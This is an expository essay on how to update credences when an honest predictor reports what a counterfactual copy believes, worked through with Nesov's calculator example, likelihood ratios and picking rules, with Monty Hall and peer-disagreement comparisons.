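# Updating on what a predictor says a counterfactual copy of you believes

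## Predictors, alternate worlds and how evidence is weighed

Hearing that a competent person disagrees with you is usually a reason to become less sure. Suppose a being you have every reason to trust tells you that in an alternate world much like this one, you hold the opposite of a belief you hold here. Should you become less sure of that belief, given that your counterpart reasons exactly as you do and took the same care?

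There are reasons for both answers. If another version of you used the same method and reached the opposite conclusion, it looks arbitrary to side with the version you happen to be. But you already knew that your method sometimes fails, so learning that things might have gone differently hardly tells you anything new. The right answer depends on details that the story leaves out, above all how the being came to mention that world and not another. Explaining why requires an exact example and the standard rule for weighing evidence.

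### The predictor

Predictors of this kind entered philosophy through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that Robert Nozick presented in a 1969 essay. As *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes it, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either nothing or $1 million. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a superb record has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it foresaw that you would take both. Taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, but the people who leave with $1 million are almost always those who took one box. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

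On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the predictor is called Omega. Omega is a hypothetical superintelligence whose predictions are perfect in some problems and nearly perfect in others. The forum's entry on Omega warns that perfect predictors can leave some counterfactuals undefined. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, it is unclear what would happen if you did something a perfect predictor had foreseen you would not do. This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the present problem, because Omega reports a belief from another world and nothing you do in this one could prove the report wrong.

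Here, Omega must be completely honest, with no word-twisting, and able to compute what you would do in a situation that never came about. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an earlier LessWrong thought experiment, stipulates both qualities.

### The calculator

The rest of the discussion uses an example that Nesov posted to the same forum on 31 January 2011. You are taking a test, and one question is whether Q is even. Q is a formula that works out to some whole number, but it is too complicated for you to evaluate, and nothing about it suggests whether the number is even or odd. You have an old calculator that gives the right parity 99% of the time. Its errors are random, so if you typed in the same formula again, it would again have a 99% chance of getting it right. You type in Q, and the display shows "even".

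How sure should you be? The usual word for a degree of belief is *credence*, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Before you touched the calculator, your credence that Q is even was 1/2. At that point there were four ways things could go, with these probabilities:

| | Display shows "even" | Display shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
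| Q is odd | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

Seeing "even" rules out the right-hand column. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.5, and Q is even in 0.495 of that. Your new credence that Q is even is 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99.

A *counterfactual copy* is you as you would be in an alternate world. In Nesov's example, the alternate world has the same test, formula and machine, and it matches this one until you finish typing. Then the display shows "odd". The shared history doesn't rule this out, because the machine's errors are random. Your copy sees the display, does the same calculation you did, and reaches a credence of 0.99 that Q is odd. Neither of you has reasoned badly, but if arithmetic is the same in both worlds, as is natural to assume, then Q has one value and one of you is highly confident in a falsehood.

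On the ordinary reading, a statement about your copy describes what you would have believed if the display had shown something else, and the copy need not exist. On a more literal reading, the copy could be as real as you are. The calculator's errors might come from quantum events, and on the many-worlds interpretation every possible outcome of such an event happens in some branch of reality. The rule for weighing evidence is the same on both readings.

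### What to believe and what to do

Omega now appears and tells you about your copy. Two different questions arise, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One question is whether your credence that Q is even should fall below 0.99. The question Nesov posed is instead about choice. Omega offers to write any answer you choose on the copy's test sheet, regardless of what the copy would have written, and you must decide which answer that should be.

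The 2011 discussion often failed to separate the question of what to believe about Q from the question of what to choose. One reader found the problem easy, reasoning that Q is most likely even, so the copy's calculator has most likely made an error, so Omega should write "even". Another noticed that your order takes effect only where the display shows "odd", which is mostly where Q is odd, and concluded that Omega's offer must itself be evidence that Q is odd. The first reader inferred a choice directly from a belief, while the second inferred a belief about Q from the circumstances in which a choice matters. Either step might be defensible, but each needs a further argument, because answering one question does not by itself answer the other.

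*Counterfactual Mugging* is a clean test case for the distinction because you have all the relevant information. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay the $100 on tails. You know how the coin landed, that Omega is honest, and that paying will gain you nothing in this world. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Some readers answered that they would of course pay, and others saw no reason to. They could disagree about this while agreeing on every fact about the coin, so settling what to believe does not always settle what to do.

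*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) recommends that anyone trying to understand or design an agent, whether a person, an algorithm or an institution, separate the system that forms beliefs from the system that makes decisions. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the player first judges how informative the predictor's data are and then chooses on the basis of that judgment. A player who believes that the data make the predictor close to omniscient should prefer to take only one box.

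In the calculator case, too, it makes sense to settle what to believe before what to choose. You can work out what to believe about Q without deciding how much you care about a test sheet in another world, or whether to judge a policy from your position before or after the display lit up.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, meaning it has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing. A credence of 1/2 is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1.

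In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If the claim is that Q is even and the evidence is that the display shows "even", the ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Your prior odds were 1 to 1, so your posterior odds are 99 to 1, which is the credence of 0.99 from the table.

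The table also shows why the rule works. After the display lights up, the odds are the upper number in the left-hand column divided by the lower one, (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.01). This can be regrouped as (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.99 / 0.01), which is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The calculation doesn't use the overall probability of seeing that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that this probability is usually difficult or even impossible to assess, and that comparing two hypotheses makes it unnecessary. Nobody knows how likely an all-knowing being is to turn up during a test, but we can update on what it says without knowing this.

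The calculator's 99% reliability leaves you 99% sure in this example only because your prior odds were 1 to 1. Suppose you had known that the examiner picked Q from a list in which only one formula in ten is even. Your prior odds would have been 1 to 9, and the same display would have raised them to 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, a credence of about 0.92. If only one formula in a hundred were even, you would have ended at 1 to 1, a credence of 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 99 in all of these cases because it measures the strength of the evidence from the display, which doesn't depend on your prior odds.

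If two pieces of evidence are independent once the truth about Q is fixed, you multiply your odds by both likelihood ratios. Suppose you borrow a second calculator, just as reliable as yours, and type in the same formula. If it also shows "even", your odds go from 99 to 1 up to 9,801 to 1. If it shows "odd", the likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.99 = 1/99, and your odds fall back to 1 to 1, where they started. A photograph of your own calculator's display also shows "even", but it isn't independent evidence and adds nothing, because once you have seen the display, the photograph would look the same whether Q is even or odd.

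Omega's report could lower your credence because an equally good machine in the alternate world, given the same formula, showed "odd". If that result counts as a second reading of Q, your credence should drop from 0.99 to 1/2, but if the result is more like the photograph, your credence should stay at 0.99.

### When a report counts as evidence

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves your credence unchanged, because updating multiplies your prior odds by that ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the more general Weak Likelihood Principle: an observation supports a hypothesis if and only if the observation is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

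Suppose a fault freezes your calculator's display on "even" whatever you type. You would be certain to see "even" whether Q is even or odd, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your credence should stay at 1/2, although the display looks just as it did before.

The ratio can also be 1 when the calculator works as described. Suppose a friend operates it out of your sight and wants to show you the word "even", so the friend keeps retyping the formula until the display shows it, then calls you over. This will probably take one attempt if Q is even and about a hundred on average if Q is odd. You will eventually see "even" either way, so the ratio is 1 if you cannot tell how many attempts there were. Had your friend typed the formula once and shown you whatever came up, the ratio would have been 99. You see the same word in both cases, but you should be undecided in the first and almost certain in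 the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is true of science generally, since what a result shows about a hypothesis depends on the conditions of the observation and on how the experimenter set things up, and can seldom be determined from the result alone.

Omega's report is very surprising, but its weight as evidence depends only on how likely it is if Q is odd compared with if Q is even. Suppose the chance of Omega appearing with exactly this report is one in a billion whether Q is even or odd. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and your credence that Q is even stays at 0.99. If the chance is instead two in a billion when Q is odd, your odds that Q is even halve from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and your credence falls to about 0.98. To bring your credence down to 1/2, the report would have to be 99 times as likely if Q is odd as if Q is even.

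The other is that the report is certainly true. Omega does not lie, so there is an alternate world, in whatever sense such worlds exist, where your display shows "odd" and you believe it. Your friend with the calculator also told the truth, since the display did show "even". But knowing that a report is honest doesn't tell you how probable it was that you would receive that report rather than another. For Omega's report, that probability depends on whether Omega picked the world by chance or searched for one in which you disagree.

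## A world picked at random and a world picked because it disagrees

On 1 February 2011, the day after Nesov posted the calculator problem, one reader suggested asking Omega what rules it was following. The reader's example was the belief that 2+2=4, held with a tiny allowance for being deceived, but the same reasoning applies to the calculator. If Omega visits you in every world and always looks for an alternate world in which you believe the opposite, its report gives you no new information, so your credence should not change. If Omega still visits you in every world but picks the alternate world at random and tells you whatever you believe there, your credence should fall to about one half when that belief is the opposite of yours.

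Omega's *picking rule* is the procedure it uses to choose which world to report. Under the *contrast rule*, Omega always reports a world where you believe the opposite of what you believe here. Under the *random rule*, Omega draws a world at random from a *pool*, a weighted set of alternate worlds, and reports whatever you believe there.

Other readers made the same distinction. One pointed out that the other world was picked only because it had the opposite answer, which isn't true of your own world. Another thought of the worlds as quantum branches and noted that a branch picked at random would most likely contain a calculator that agrees with yours, so disagreement would be surprising. Neither reader worked through the full calculation, which is short. It assumes that you know which rule Omega follows, that Q is the same number in every world in the pool, and that Omega would have visited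 you whatever your display had shown.

### Working out the two cases

When Omega speaks, your odds that Q is even are 99 to 1. Whatever the picking rule, the report changes them in the usual way:

**posterior odds = 99 × P(report | Q even) / P(report | Q odd)**

The report is that in the alternate world your display shows "odd" and you believe that Q is odd.

Under the contrast rule, Omega searches until it finds a world where your calculator gives the opposite answer. If Q is even, these are the 1% of worlds in the pool where the calculator errs. If Q is odd, they are the 99% where it is right. Omega finds one in either case, so the report has a probability of 1 whether Q is even or odd. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which leaves your odds that Q is even at 99 to 1 and your credence at 0.99.

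Under the random rule, Omega picks one world at random and reports what the calculator there displays. That display is "odd" with probability 0.01 if Q is even and 0.99 if Q is odd. Your odds that Q is even become 99 × 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 1, so your credence falls to 1/2. The copy's display has the same effect as a second calculator on your desk showing "odd".

In 10,000 tests where your display shows "even", Q is on average even in 9,900 and odd in 100. If Omega follows the contrast rule, it reports disagreement in all 10,000, so the report doesn't narrow down which of these tests you are taking. If Omega follows the random rule, it reports disagreement in 99 of the 9,900 tests where Q is even (1%) and in 99 of the 100 tests where Q is odd (99%), so Q is even in half of those 198 tests. In the other 9,802 tests, Omega reports that your copy agrees with you, and Q is even in all but one of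 them.

| Picking rule and report | Probability if Q is even | Probability if Q is odd | Your new credence that Q is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast rule: your copy disagrees | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Random rule: your copy disagrees | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Random rule: your copy agrees | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

The table also shows why a report under the contrast rule gives you no reason to change your credence. With the random rule, you expect a tiny rise in your credence about 98% of the time and a large fall about 2% of the time. These balance, because 0.9802 × 0.9999 + 0.0198 × 0.5 comes to 0.99, the credence you started with. With the contrast rule, you know in advance what Omega will report, so if that report were a good reason to lower your credence, you would have had the same reason before hearing it. By the same argument, your credence should not rise when an Omega that always looks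 for a world in which you agree reports that you agree there.

### The same difference in a game show

The Monty Hall problem, a game show puzzle, works in much the same way. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and you pick Door 1. The host knows where the car is and chooses to open Door 3, which does not hide it. The chance that the car is behind Door 1 is still 1/3, so switching to Door 2 improves your chances. In *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (2008), Rosenthal has the host slip on a banana peel and open Door 3 by accident, and the car happens not to be there. The same door is open, but the car is now equally likely to be behind Door 1 or Door 2.

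Rosenthal explains this by comparing likelihoods. A host who avoids the car on purpose opens Door 3 half the time if the car is behind Door 1, since he could equally well have opened Door 2, and every time if the car is behind Door 2. If the host falls against Door 3 by accident, it is certain to have no car behind it whether the car is behind Door 1 or Door 2. A deliberate reveal therefore leaves your credence in Door 1 at 1/3, while an accidental one raises it to 1/2. For the calculator, a deliberately chosen disagreement leaves your credence at 0.99, while a chance disagreement lowers it to 1/2.

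Even when you are sure that a host will deliberately reveal a door without a car, which door he opens can tell you something about your first choice. Rosenthal also imagines a very tired host who always opens the lowest-numbered door he can. Again you pick Door 1. If this host opens Door 3, the car must be behind Door 2, because otherwise he would have opened Door 2. If he opens Door 2, the car is equally likely to be behind Door 1 or Door 3.

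Omega could reveal extra information in the same way. Suppose it follows the contrast rule by drawing worlds at random until it finds one where you disagree, and then tells you how many it drew. If you disagreed in the first world, your credence should fall to 1/2, as it would under the random rule. If you agreed in the first and disagreed in the second, the two results cancel and your odds stay at 99 to 1. If Omega needed three draws, your odds rise to 9,801 to 1. A longer search favors your answer because it is evidence that disagreeing worlds are rare. If Omega doesn't tell you how many worlds it drew, its report shouldn't change your credence.

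In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern trace mistakes about such puzzles to working in a "naive space", which lists the ways the world might be but leaves out the speaker's protocol, meaning what the speaker would say in each circumstance. In one of their examples, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If a ignores the protocol, he will reason that the answer "b" leaves either him or c as the survivor, so his chance of execution has dropped from 2/3 to 1/2. But he would draw the same conclusion from the answer "c", so this reasoning would let him lower his estimate before the jailer answered.

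What he should conclude depends on the jailer's protocol. If the jailer chooses at random when both b and c are going to die, he is half as likely to say "b" if a is the survivor as if c is, so a's chance of execution is still 2/3. If a knows that the jailer avoids naming c whenever possible, hearing "c" means that b is certain to live. The statement that c will die is true under both protocols, but a learns more from it under the second.

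For the calculator, the naive space contains just two possibilities, that Q is even and that Q is odd. Both include worlds with an "odd" display, so the truth of Omega's statement can't favor either, but the fact that Omega made it might. Grünwald and Halpern give the exact condition under which you can update on the truth of a statement alone: the probability of hearing it must be the same in every situation in which it is true. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*. The contrast rule meets it, since Omega is certain to report disagreement whether Q is even or odd, but the random rule does not, since the probability of that report is 0.01 if Q is even and 0.99 if Q is odd.

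Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather infrequently. In one example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), it can't hold at all. Someone rolls a die out of your sight and tells you either that the result is from 1 to 4 or that it is from 3 to 6. If the roll is a 3 or a 4, both statements are true, and the speaker picks one at random. Suppose you hear that the result is from 1 to 4. The probabilities are then 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a roll of 1 or 2 was certain to produce that statement, while a 3 or a 4 had only an even chance of producing it. If you only ruled out 5 and 6, you would wrongly give each remaining number a probability of 1/4. Updating on what you hear is fine so long as the possibilities you start from include the ways you might have come to hear it.

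### Why the answer is one half

The calculator's reliability doesn't affect your final odds under the random rule. If it were right only 60% of the time, your display would raise your odds to 60/40, and a random copy's "odd" would bring them back to 50/50. If it were right 999,999 times in a million, your display would make you almost certain, and a random copy's "odd" would still bring you back to 50/50. The two readings cancel because greater reliability strengthens both as evidence by the same amount.

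It also doesn't matter whether the two machines are independent. To show this, we can write the two displays as a pair, with yours first, so that you have learned (even, odd), and we need only two assumptions.

One is that the readings are interchangeable. Nothing marks out your machine as better than your copy's, so for any given Q, the pair (even, odd) is exactly as probable as the pair (odd, even). The other is that errors are symmetric between even and odd, so that turning every "even" into "odd" and vice versa, including the true parity of Q, leaves the probabilities alone. It follows that

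P(even, odd | Q even) = P(odd, even | Q odd) = P(even, odd | Q odd).

The first step uses symmetry and the second uses interchangeability. Since the first and last probabilities are equal, a split pair has a likelihood ratio of 1, and your credence returns to what it was before either display lit up.

That credence is 1/2 only because nothing about Q suggested whether it was even or odd. Suppose again that the examiner picked Q from a list in which one formula in ten is even. Your display raises your credence that Q is even from 0.1 to about 0.92, and hearing about a randomly picked copy who saw "odd" lowers it back to 0.1, so you should think your copy is probably right.

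The answer changes if either assumption fails. Suppose the calculator is right 99% of the time when Q is even but only 90% of the time when Q is odd. It then wrongly shows "even" more often than it wrongly shows "odd", so an "odd" display is stronger evidence. Your own "even" gives you odds of 0.99/0.10, or 9.9 to 1, that Q is even. A random copy's "odd" multiplies those odds by 0.01/0.90, which leaves a credence of about 0.10. Or suppose errors are symmetric but the copies in the pool have a calculator that is right only 90% of the time. Your odds then fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, which leaves a credence of about 0.92 that Q is even.

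Philosophers have debated a similar question about disagreement between people. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen describes a case in which you and a friend regularly split restaurant bills in your heads. When you have disagreed in the past, each of you has been right equally often. Tonight you calculate your share as $43, and your friend calculates it as $45. Many people agree that you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. Your track records make you and your friend interchangeable, much as having the same machine makes you and your copy interchangeable.

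You can't conclude that your friend slipped this time just because you got $43. Christensen discusses a principle called Independence, which rules this out by requiring you to judge the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning behind your own answer. In the calculator case you don't need a special principle. You have already counted your display's odds of 99 to 1, so also using it to dismiss your copy's reading would count it twice.

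Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends conciliationism, the view that you should generally move toward the opinions of people who seem as well qualified as you are, while acknowledging that others have pronounced it dead. Much of the difficulty with the view lies in cases where it is unclear how reliable each side is, or whether the dispute itself should affect your opinion of the other person. The calculator example fixes the reliability in advance. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) discusses whether you should regard your own judgments and another person's as an outsider would regard the readings of two thermometers. This is hard to do with political convictions, but it is easy here because your belief and your copy's both come from reading an instrument.

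The restaurant case also fits the random rule, because your friend was going to announce a figure whatever it turned out to be. If a waiter had instead gone from table to table until he found somebody who calculated your share as $45, that person's answer would be very weak evidence, even if they were as good at arithmetic as your friend. *Conciliationism and merely possible disagreement* (2015) includes a condition on selection in its account of disagreement, both actual and merely possible.

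### When copies make the same mistakes

You and your copy have the same model of calculator and the same habits, so a flaw that misleads one of you might well mislead the other. In Nesov's example the errors are random, but suppose they sometimes have a common cause, such as a fault in how the chip handles this formula.

A simple model is enough to see the effect. With some probability, the two machines share a single result, which is right 99% of the time. Otherwise they work independently, and each is right 99% of the time. The more often the machines share a result, the less often they disagree. But sharing makes disagreement rarer by the same factor whether Q is even or odd, so when a random copy does disagree, you still go back to 1/2. Agreement is another matter:

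| Chance that the machines share a result | Odds that Q is even if a random copy agrees | Chance of hearing that the copy disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,801 to 1 | 1.98% |
| 1% | about 4,926 to 1 | 1.96% |
| 10% | about 900 to 1 | 1.78% |
| 50% | about 195 to 1 | 0.99% |
| 90% | about 110 to 1 | 0.20% |
| 100% | 99 to 1 | 0 |

Even a 1% chance that the machines share a result halves the odds you get from agreement. Two independent machines would both be wrong only once in 10,000 times, so a small chance of a common fault can become the main reason both fail. If the machines always share a result, your copy was bound to agree, and you gain nothing from its agreement, as with the photograph of your own display.

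Failures can also be linked so that one rules out the others. Suppose the pool plus your own world makes exactly 100 worlds, and you know that the calculator fails in exactly one of them. Omega picks one of the other 99 at random. If Q is even, your calculator works, and the chance of drawing the faulty one is 1/99. If Q is odd, yours is the faulty one, and every other display shows "odd". A disagreeing copy therefore multiplies your odds that Q is even by 1/99, which again brings the probability to 1/2. An agreeing copy would make you certain that Q is even, since two machines can't both be faulty.

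You can judge how much a random copy's disagreement is worth as evidence if you know that the two of you are interchangeable and that errors are symmetric. To judge its agreement, you also need to know how correlated your errors are, which is much harder to find out. Christensen notes that how much believers depend on one another matters whenever several people's opinions are involved.

In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor who is 0.97 confident in a dose asks an equally qualified colleague for an independent opinion, and the colleague is 0.96 confident. Christensen says the doctor's confidence should rise, although splitting the difference would lower it slightly. If both started from 1/2 and their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to about 32.3 × 24, or 776 to 1, a credence of about 0.999. If both had relied on the same misprinted table, the colleague's answer would add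 almost nothing.

### Reports about several copies

Omega might draw more than one world. Suppose it draws *n* worlds at random, with independent errors, and tells you that your display shows "odd" in *k* of them. Each copy that saw "even" multiplies your odds by 99, and each copy that saw "odd" divides them by 99. Counting your own display, the odds that Q is even are

**99^(1 + n − 2k) to 1.**

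Your own display counts the same as each copy's, and only the margin between the two totals matters. If one of two copies reports "odd", the copies cancel out and your own reading leaves you at 0.99. If both report "odd", the majority disagrees with your reading and your credence falls to 0.01. If two of three report "odd", there are two readings on each side and your credence is 1/2.

Omega could also give you a vaguer report, that *at least one* of the copies it drew saw "odd". If it drew *N* worlds, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N if Q is even and 1 − 0.01^N if Q is odd. Putting these into the formula gives:

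| Copies drawn | Chance that at least one saw "odd", if Q is even | Your new credence that Q is even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | about 2% | 0.66 |
| 10 | about 10% | 0.90 |
| 100 | about 63% | 0.98 |

With one copy, this is the random rule. As the number of copies grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one of them saw "odd" even if Q is even, so your credence rises back toward 0.99, the answer for the contrast rule. The contrast rule is what you get when Omega can search as many worlds as it needs. Omega's report then loses value because a large enough search will find a disagreement whether Q is even or odd.

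A small change in the wording of Omega's report can reverse its effect. If Omega drew ten worlds and tells you that *exactly* one copy saw "odd", then nine saw "even", and your odds that Q is even rise to 99^9 to 1. If it tells you that *at least* one saw "odd", your credence that Q is even drops to 0.90. The second report allows for all ten having seen "odd", which is quite likely if Q is odd and practically impossible if Q is even.

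Omega could also skip the sampling and tell you how often "odd" appears across the whole pool. Your display shows "odd" in 1% of the worlds if Q is even and in 99% of them if Q is odd, so you would then know whether Q is even. You knew from the start that the pool contains both kinds of world, but not which kind is common. Drawing a world at random gives you partial information about that.

### Whether another world can be evidence about this one

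Several people in the 2011 discussion doubted that a counterfactual could count as evidence. One objection was that you can't treat what happens in counterfactual worlds as extra observations, because you have observed only one display, in one world.

But Omega's report is part of your experience. It is an event in your own world, and you can ask how probable it was if Q is even and if Q is odd. One reader suggested thinking of Omega as having its own calculator. To find out what you believe in a randomly drawn world, Omega has to work out what a machine like yours displays when someone types in Q, with a fresh chance of error. The answer depends on Q because the machine is usually right about Q. The report can be evidence even though you never see the other display, just as a factory's test results can tell you how far to trust your thermometer even though you never see inside the factory.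 The objection succeeds when nothing about the report depends on Q. This is true of the contrast rule, and it would be true if Omega stipulated an "odd" display without working out what any calculator would show.

Another reader compared the problem to drawing a ball, without looking at it, from a bag that holds one red ball and one blue one. The chance that your ball is blue is 1/2. The reader argued that imagining a world in which you drew the red ball doesn't change that chance, any more than imagining a hippo eating an octopus would.

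This is right about imagination. You can picture an "odd" display as easily when Q is even as when it is odd, so picturing one has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio is also 1 if Omega just asks you to consider a world with an "odd" display, without saying how that world was picked. But the ball example is a poor guide to the random rule, because the two draws have no unknown cause in common. Even if Omega honestly reported that you drew red in a randomly chosen alternate world, you would learn nothing about the ball in your hand.

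To match the calculator, the example needs something hidden that affects both draws. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, and it is equally likely that 99 are blue and one is red or that 99 are red and one is blue. You draw a blue ball and become 99% sure that most of the balls are blue. Omega then reports that in a random alternate world, with the same bag and a fresh draw, you drew red. You should go back to 1/2, as you would if you had put your ball back, drawn again and got red. If Omega had instead searched for a world in which you drew red, you should stay at 99%, since both kinds of bag contain a red ball.

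Nesov replied to the suggestion of updating that you already knew the other possibility existed and didn't need Omega to point it out. This seems correct for his original problem. He did not say that Omega had picked the world with the "odd" display at random, and if the problem always concerns the opposite display, hearing it described is no evidence about Q.

The reply doesn't work against the random rule, though. Before Omega spoke, you knew that your display shows "odd" in some worlds, but you would have given a single random draw only about a 2% chance of picking one of them.

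## What to believe when the picking rule is unknown

Nesov didn't specify how Omega came to mention the world with the "odd" display, and people discussing the problem in 2011 disagreed about what follows from the omission. The commenters wedrifid and AlexMennen said the problem was underspecified. Manfred held that you must still give some probability. MinibearRex thought the report was itself a clue, since news of a disagreement suggests that Omega looked for one.

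These views are easier to combine than the argument suggests, because you can be unsure of Omega's rule just as you are unsure of Q. You can give each possible rule a credence and use the report to update your beliefs about both the rule and Q.

### Weighing two possible rules

Let *m* be your credence, before Omega reports anything, that it follows the contrast rule, and suppose that the only alternative is the random rule. Averaging the probabilities found earlier for each rule gives:

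P(report | Q even) = m + 0.01 × (1 − m)

P(report | Q odd) = m + 0.99 × (1 − m)

If *m* is 0.5, these are 0.505 and 0.995. Your odds that Q is even fall from 99:1 to about 50:1 (99 × 0.505/0.995), a credence of 0.980.

The same report is strong evidence about the picking rule. Given that your display shows "even", a random draw produces a disagreeing copy with probability 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, while the contrast rule always produces one. The report is therefore about 50 times as probable under the contrast rule, and your credence in that rule rises from 50% to 98.1%.

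AlexMennen did this calculation in the thread and got 99% for the contrast rule and 98.5% for Q being even. Both figures are slightly too high. You get them by taking the chance of a random disagreement to be 1%, the calculator's error rate. That covers the case where only your copy's calculator is wrong, but leaves out the equally probable case where only yours is wrong.

Other starting points give these results:

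| Credence in the contrast rule before the report | After the report | Credence that Q is even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 33.8% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 84.9% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 98.1% | 0.98 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.99 |

Even if you began 99% sure that Omega draws worlds at random, your credence that Q is even should fall only to 0.67. It would fall below 0.6 only if you began about 99.5% sure of random drawing.

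MinibearRex's suspicion is sound, and the table shows how strongly a disagreement supports it. A random draw seldom turns up a disagreement, while a search always does, so a disagreement is evidence of a search. This evidence is stronger when your calculator is more reliable, although reliability made no difference when you knew the draw was random. If the machine errs once in a million times, disagreement is 500,000 times as probable under the contrast rule as under a random draw. If you initially thought the two rules equally likely, the report would raise your chance of being wrong only from one in a million to about two in a million. If the machine is right 60% of the time, random disagreements are common, so the report is only about twice as probable under the contrast rule, and your credence drops from 0.60 to 0.57.

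If Omega had reported agreement instead, you would have known that it wasn't following the contrast rule, and your credence would have risen to 0.9999.

### The same sentence from different sources

Puzzles about ordinary reports have the same structure. In one well-known example, Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are? The usual answer is 1/3, but *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) points out that it tacitly assumes something about how you learned this. If you asked Mr. Smith whether he has any sons and he said yes, you have ruled out only the families with two girls, and 1/3 is right. If you happened to meet one of his children and it was a boy, the answer is 1/2, because you were twice as likely to meet a boy if both children are boys as if only one is.

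Learning the boy's name can change the answer again, depending on how you learn it. Suppose you ask Mr. Smith whether he has a son named Adam, and he says yes. A father of two boys is nearly twice as likely to have an Adam as a father of one boy, but there are half as many such fathers, so the answer is now about 1/2. Suppose instead that you ask him to name one of his sons, and he says "Adam". Any father of a boy would have given some name, so you learn nothing from it about how many boys he has, and the answer is 1/3.

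Using similar puzzles, Bar-Hillel and Falk argued in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982) that a probability model should represent both the outcome and the statistical experiment that yielded it. In the calculator problem, the outcome is the copy's "odd" display and the experiment is Omega's picking rule.

Their analysis led to a quarrel much like the one on LessWrong. Nathan objected in 1986 that they were applying mathematics to problems with "ambiguous informalities", and wanted to make sure first that a problem had a unique formal solution. A reply, *How To Solve Probability Teasers*, observes that real-life problems seldom allow only one formalization. Nathan's complaint is close to wedrifid's, and the reply is close to Manfred's.

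In the Monty Hall problem, you can see exactly how much the missing information matters. Even if the host always avoids the car on purpose, the story doesn't say which door he prefers when the car is behind Door 1, your own choice, and he is free to open either of the others. Let *q* be the probability that he then opens Door 3. If the car is behind Door 2, he has to open Door 3, so once he has opened it, the chance that switching wins is

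**1 / (1 + q).**

The textbook answer of 2/3 assumes that *q* is 1/2. For Rosenthal's tired host, *q* is 0 and switching always wins. For a host with the opposite habit, *q* is 1 and switching wins half the time, as it does after an accidental reveal. Switching is never worse than staying, so you can make the right choice without knowing *q*.

Switching is less safe if the host might not have had to open a door. He might offer the switch only to contestants who have picked the car, in which case switching always loses. Suppose you think this selective host and the ordinary one are equally likely, and that each is equally likely to open either door when he has two without a car to choose from. Switching then wins half the time. If you think the selective host is more likely than the ordinary one, staying with Door 1 is better. *Don’t Switch! Why Mathematicians’ Answer to the Monty Hall Problem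 is Wrong*, from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, accepts the mathematics of the standard answer but calls its assumptions unrealistic for the story. It also questions whether the standard tools of probability can deal with the problem properly.

### Updating without a protocol

Glenn Shafer raises a more general version of this doubt in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating* (2021). Restating an argument from a 1985 article, he argues that you may update on a piece of information only if a protocol had already identified it as something you might learn. He uses "protocol" to mean a tree in which you make an observation at each point, and each possible result leads to a different branch.

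If you make three yes-or-no observations, there are eight possible histories and 256 sets of histories. The tree of observations has only 15 points, from the one before the first observation to the eight after the last, and from the observations you can learn only that you have reached one of those points. "At least two of the answers are yes" describes one of the 256 sets but doesn't match any of the 15 points, so the tree doesn't determine what to believe if somebody tells you that.

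Bayesians usually reply that you should update on everything you have learned, including the fact that you learned it. The calculation with *m* does this for Omega's report. Shafer answers that this reply takes a protocol for granted. It requires a probability model of your entire learning process, and he argues that once this is spelled out, it is obvious that you often can't provide one.

The Judy Benjamin example, which Grünwald and Halpern discuss, shows how this happens. Judy is lost. Headquarters radios that it isn't sure where she is, but that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular half of it. Then the radio fails. To interpret the message fully, she would need to know the probability of each message headquarters might have sent and the conditions under which it would have sent it. She could hardly have known before the call what form such a model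 would need to take. A student who first thinks about Omega when it appears in the middle of a test is in the same position.

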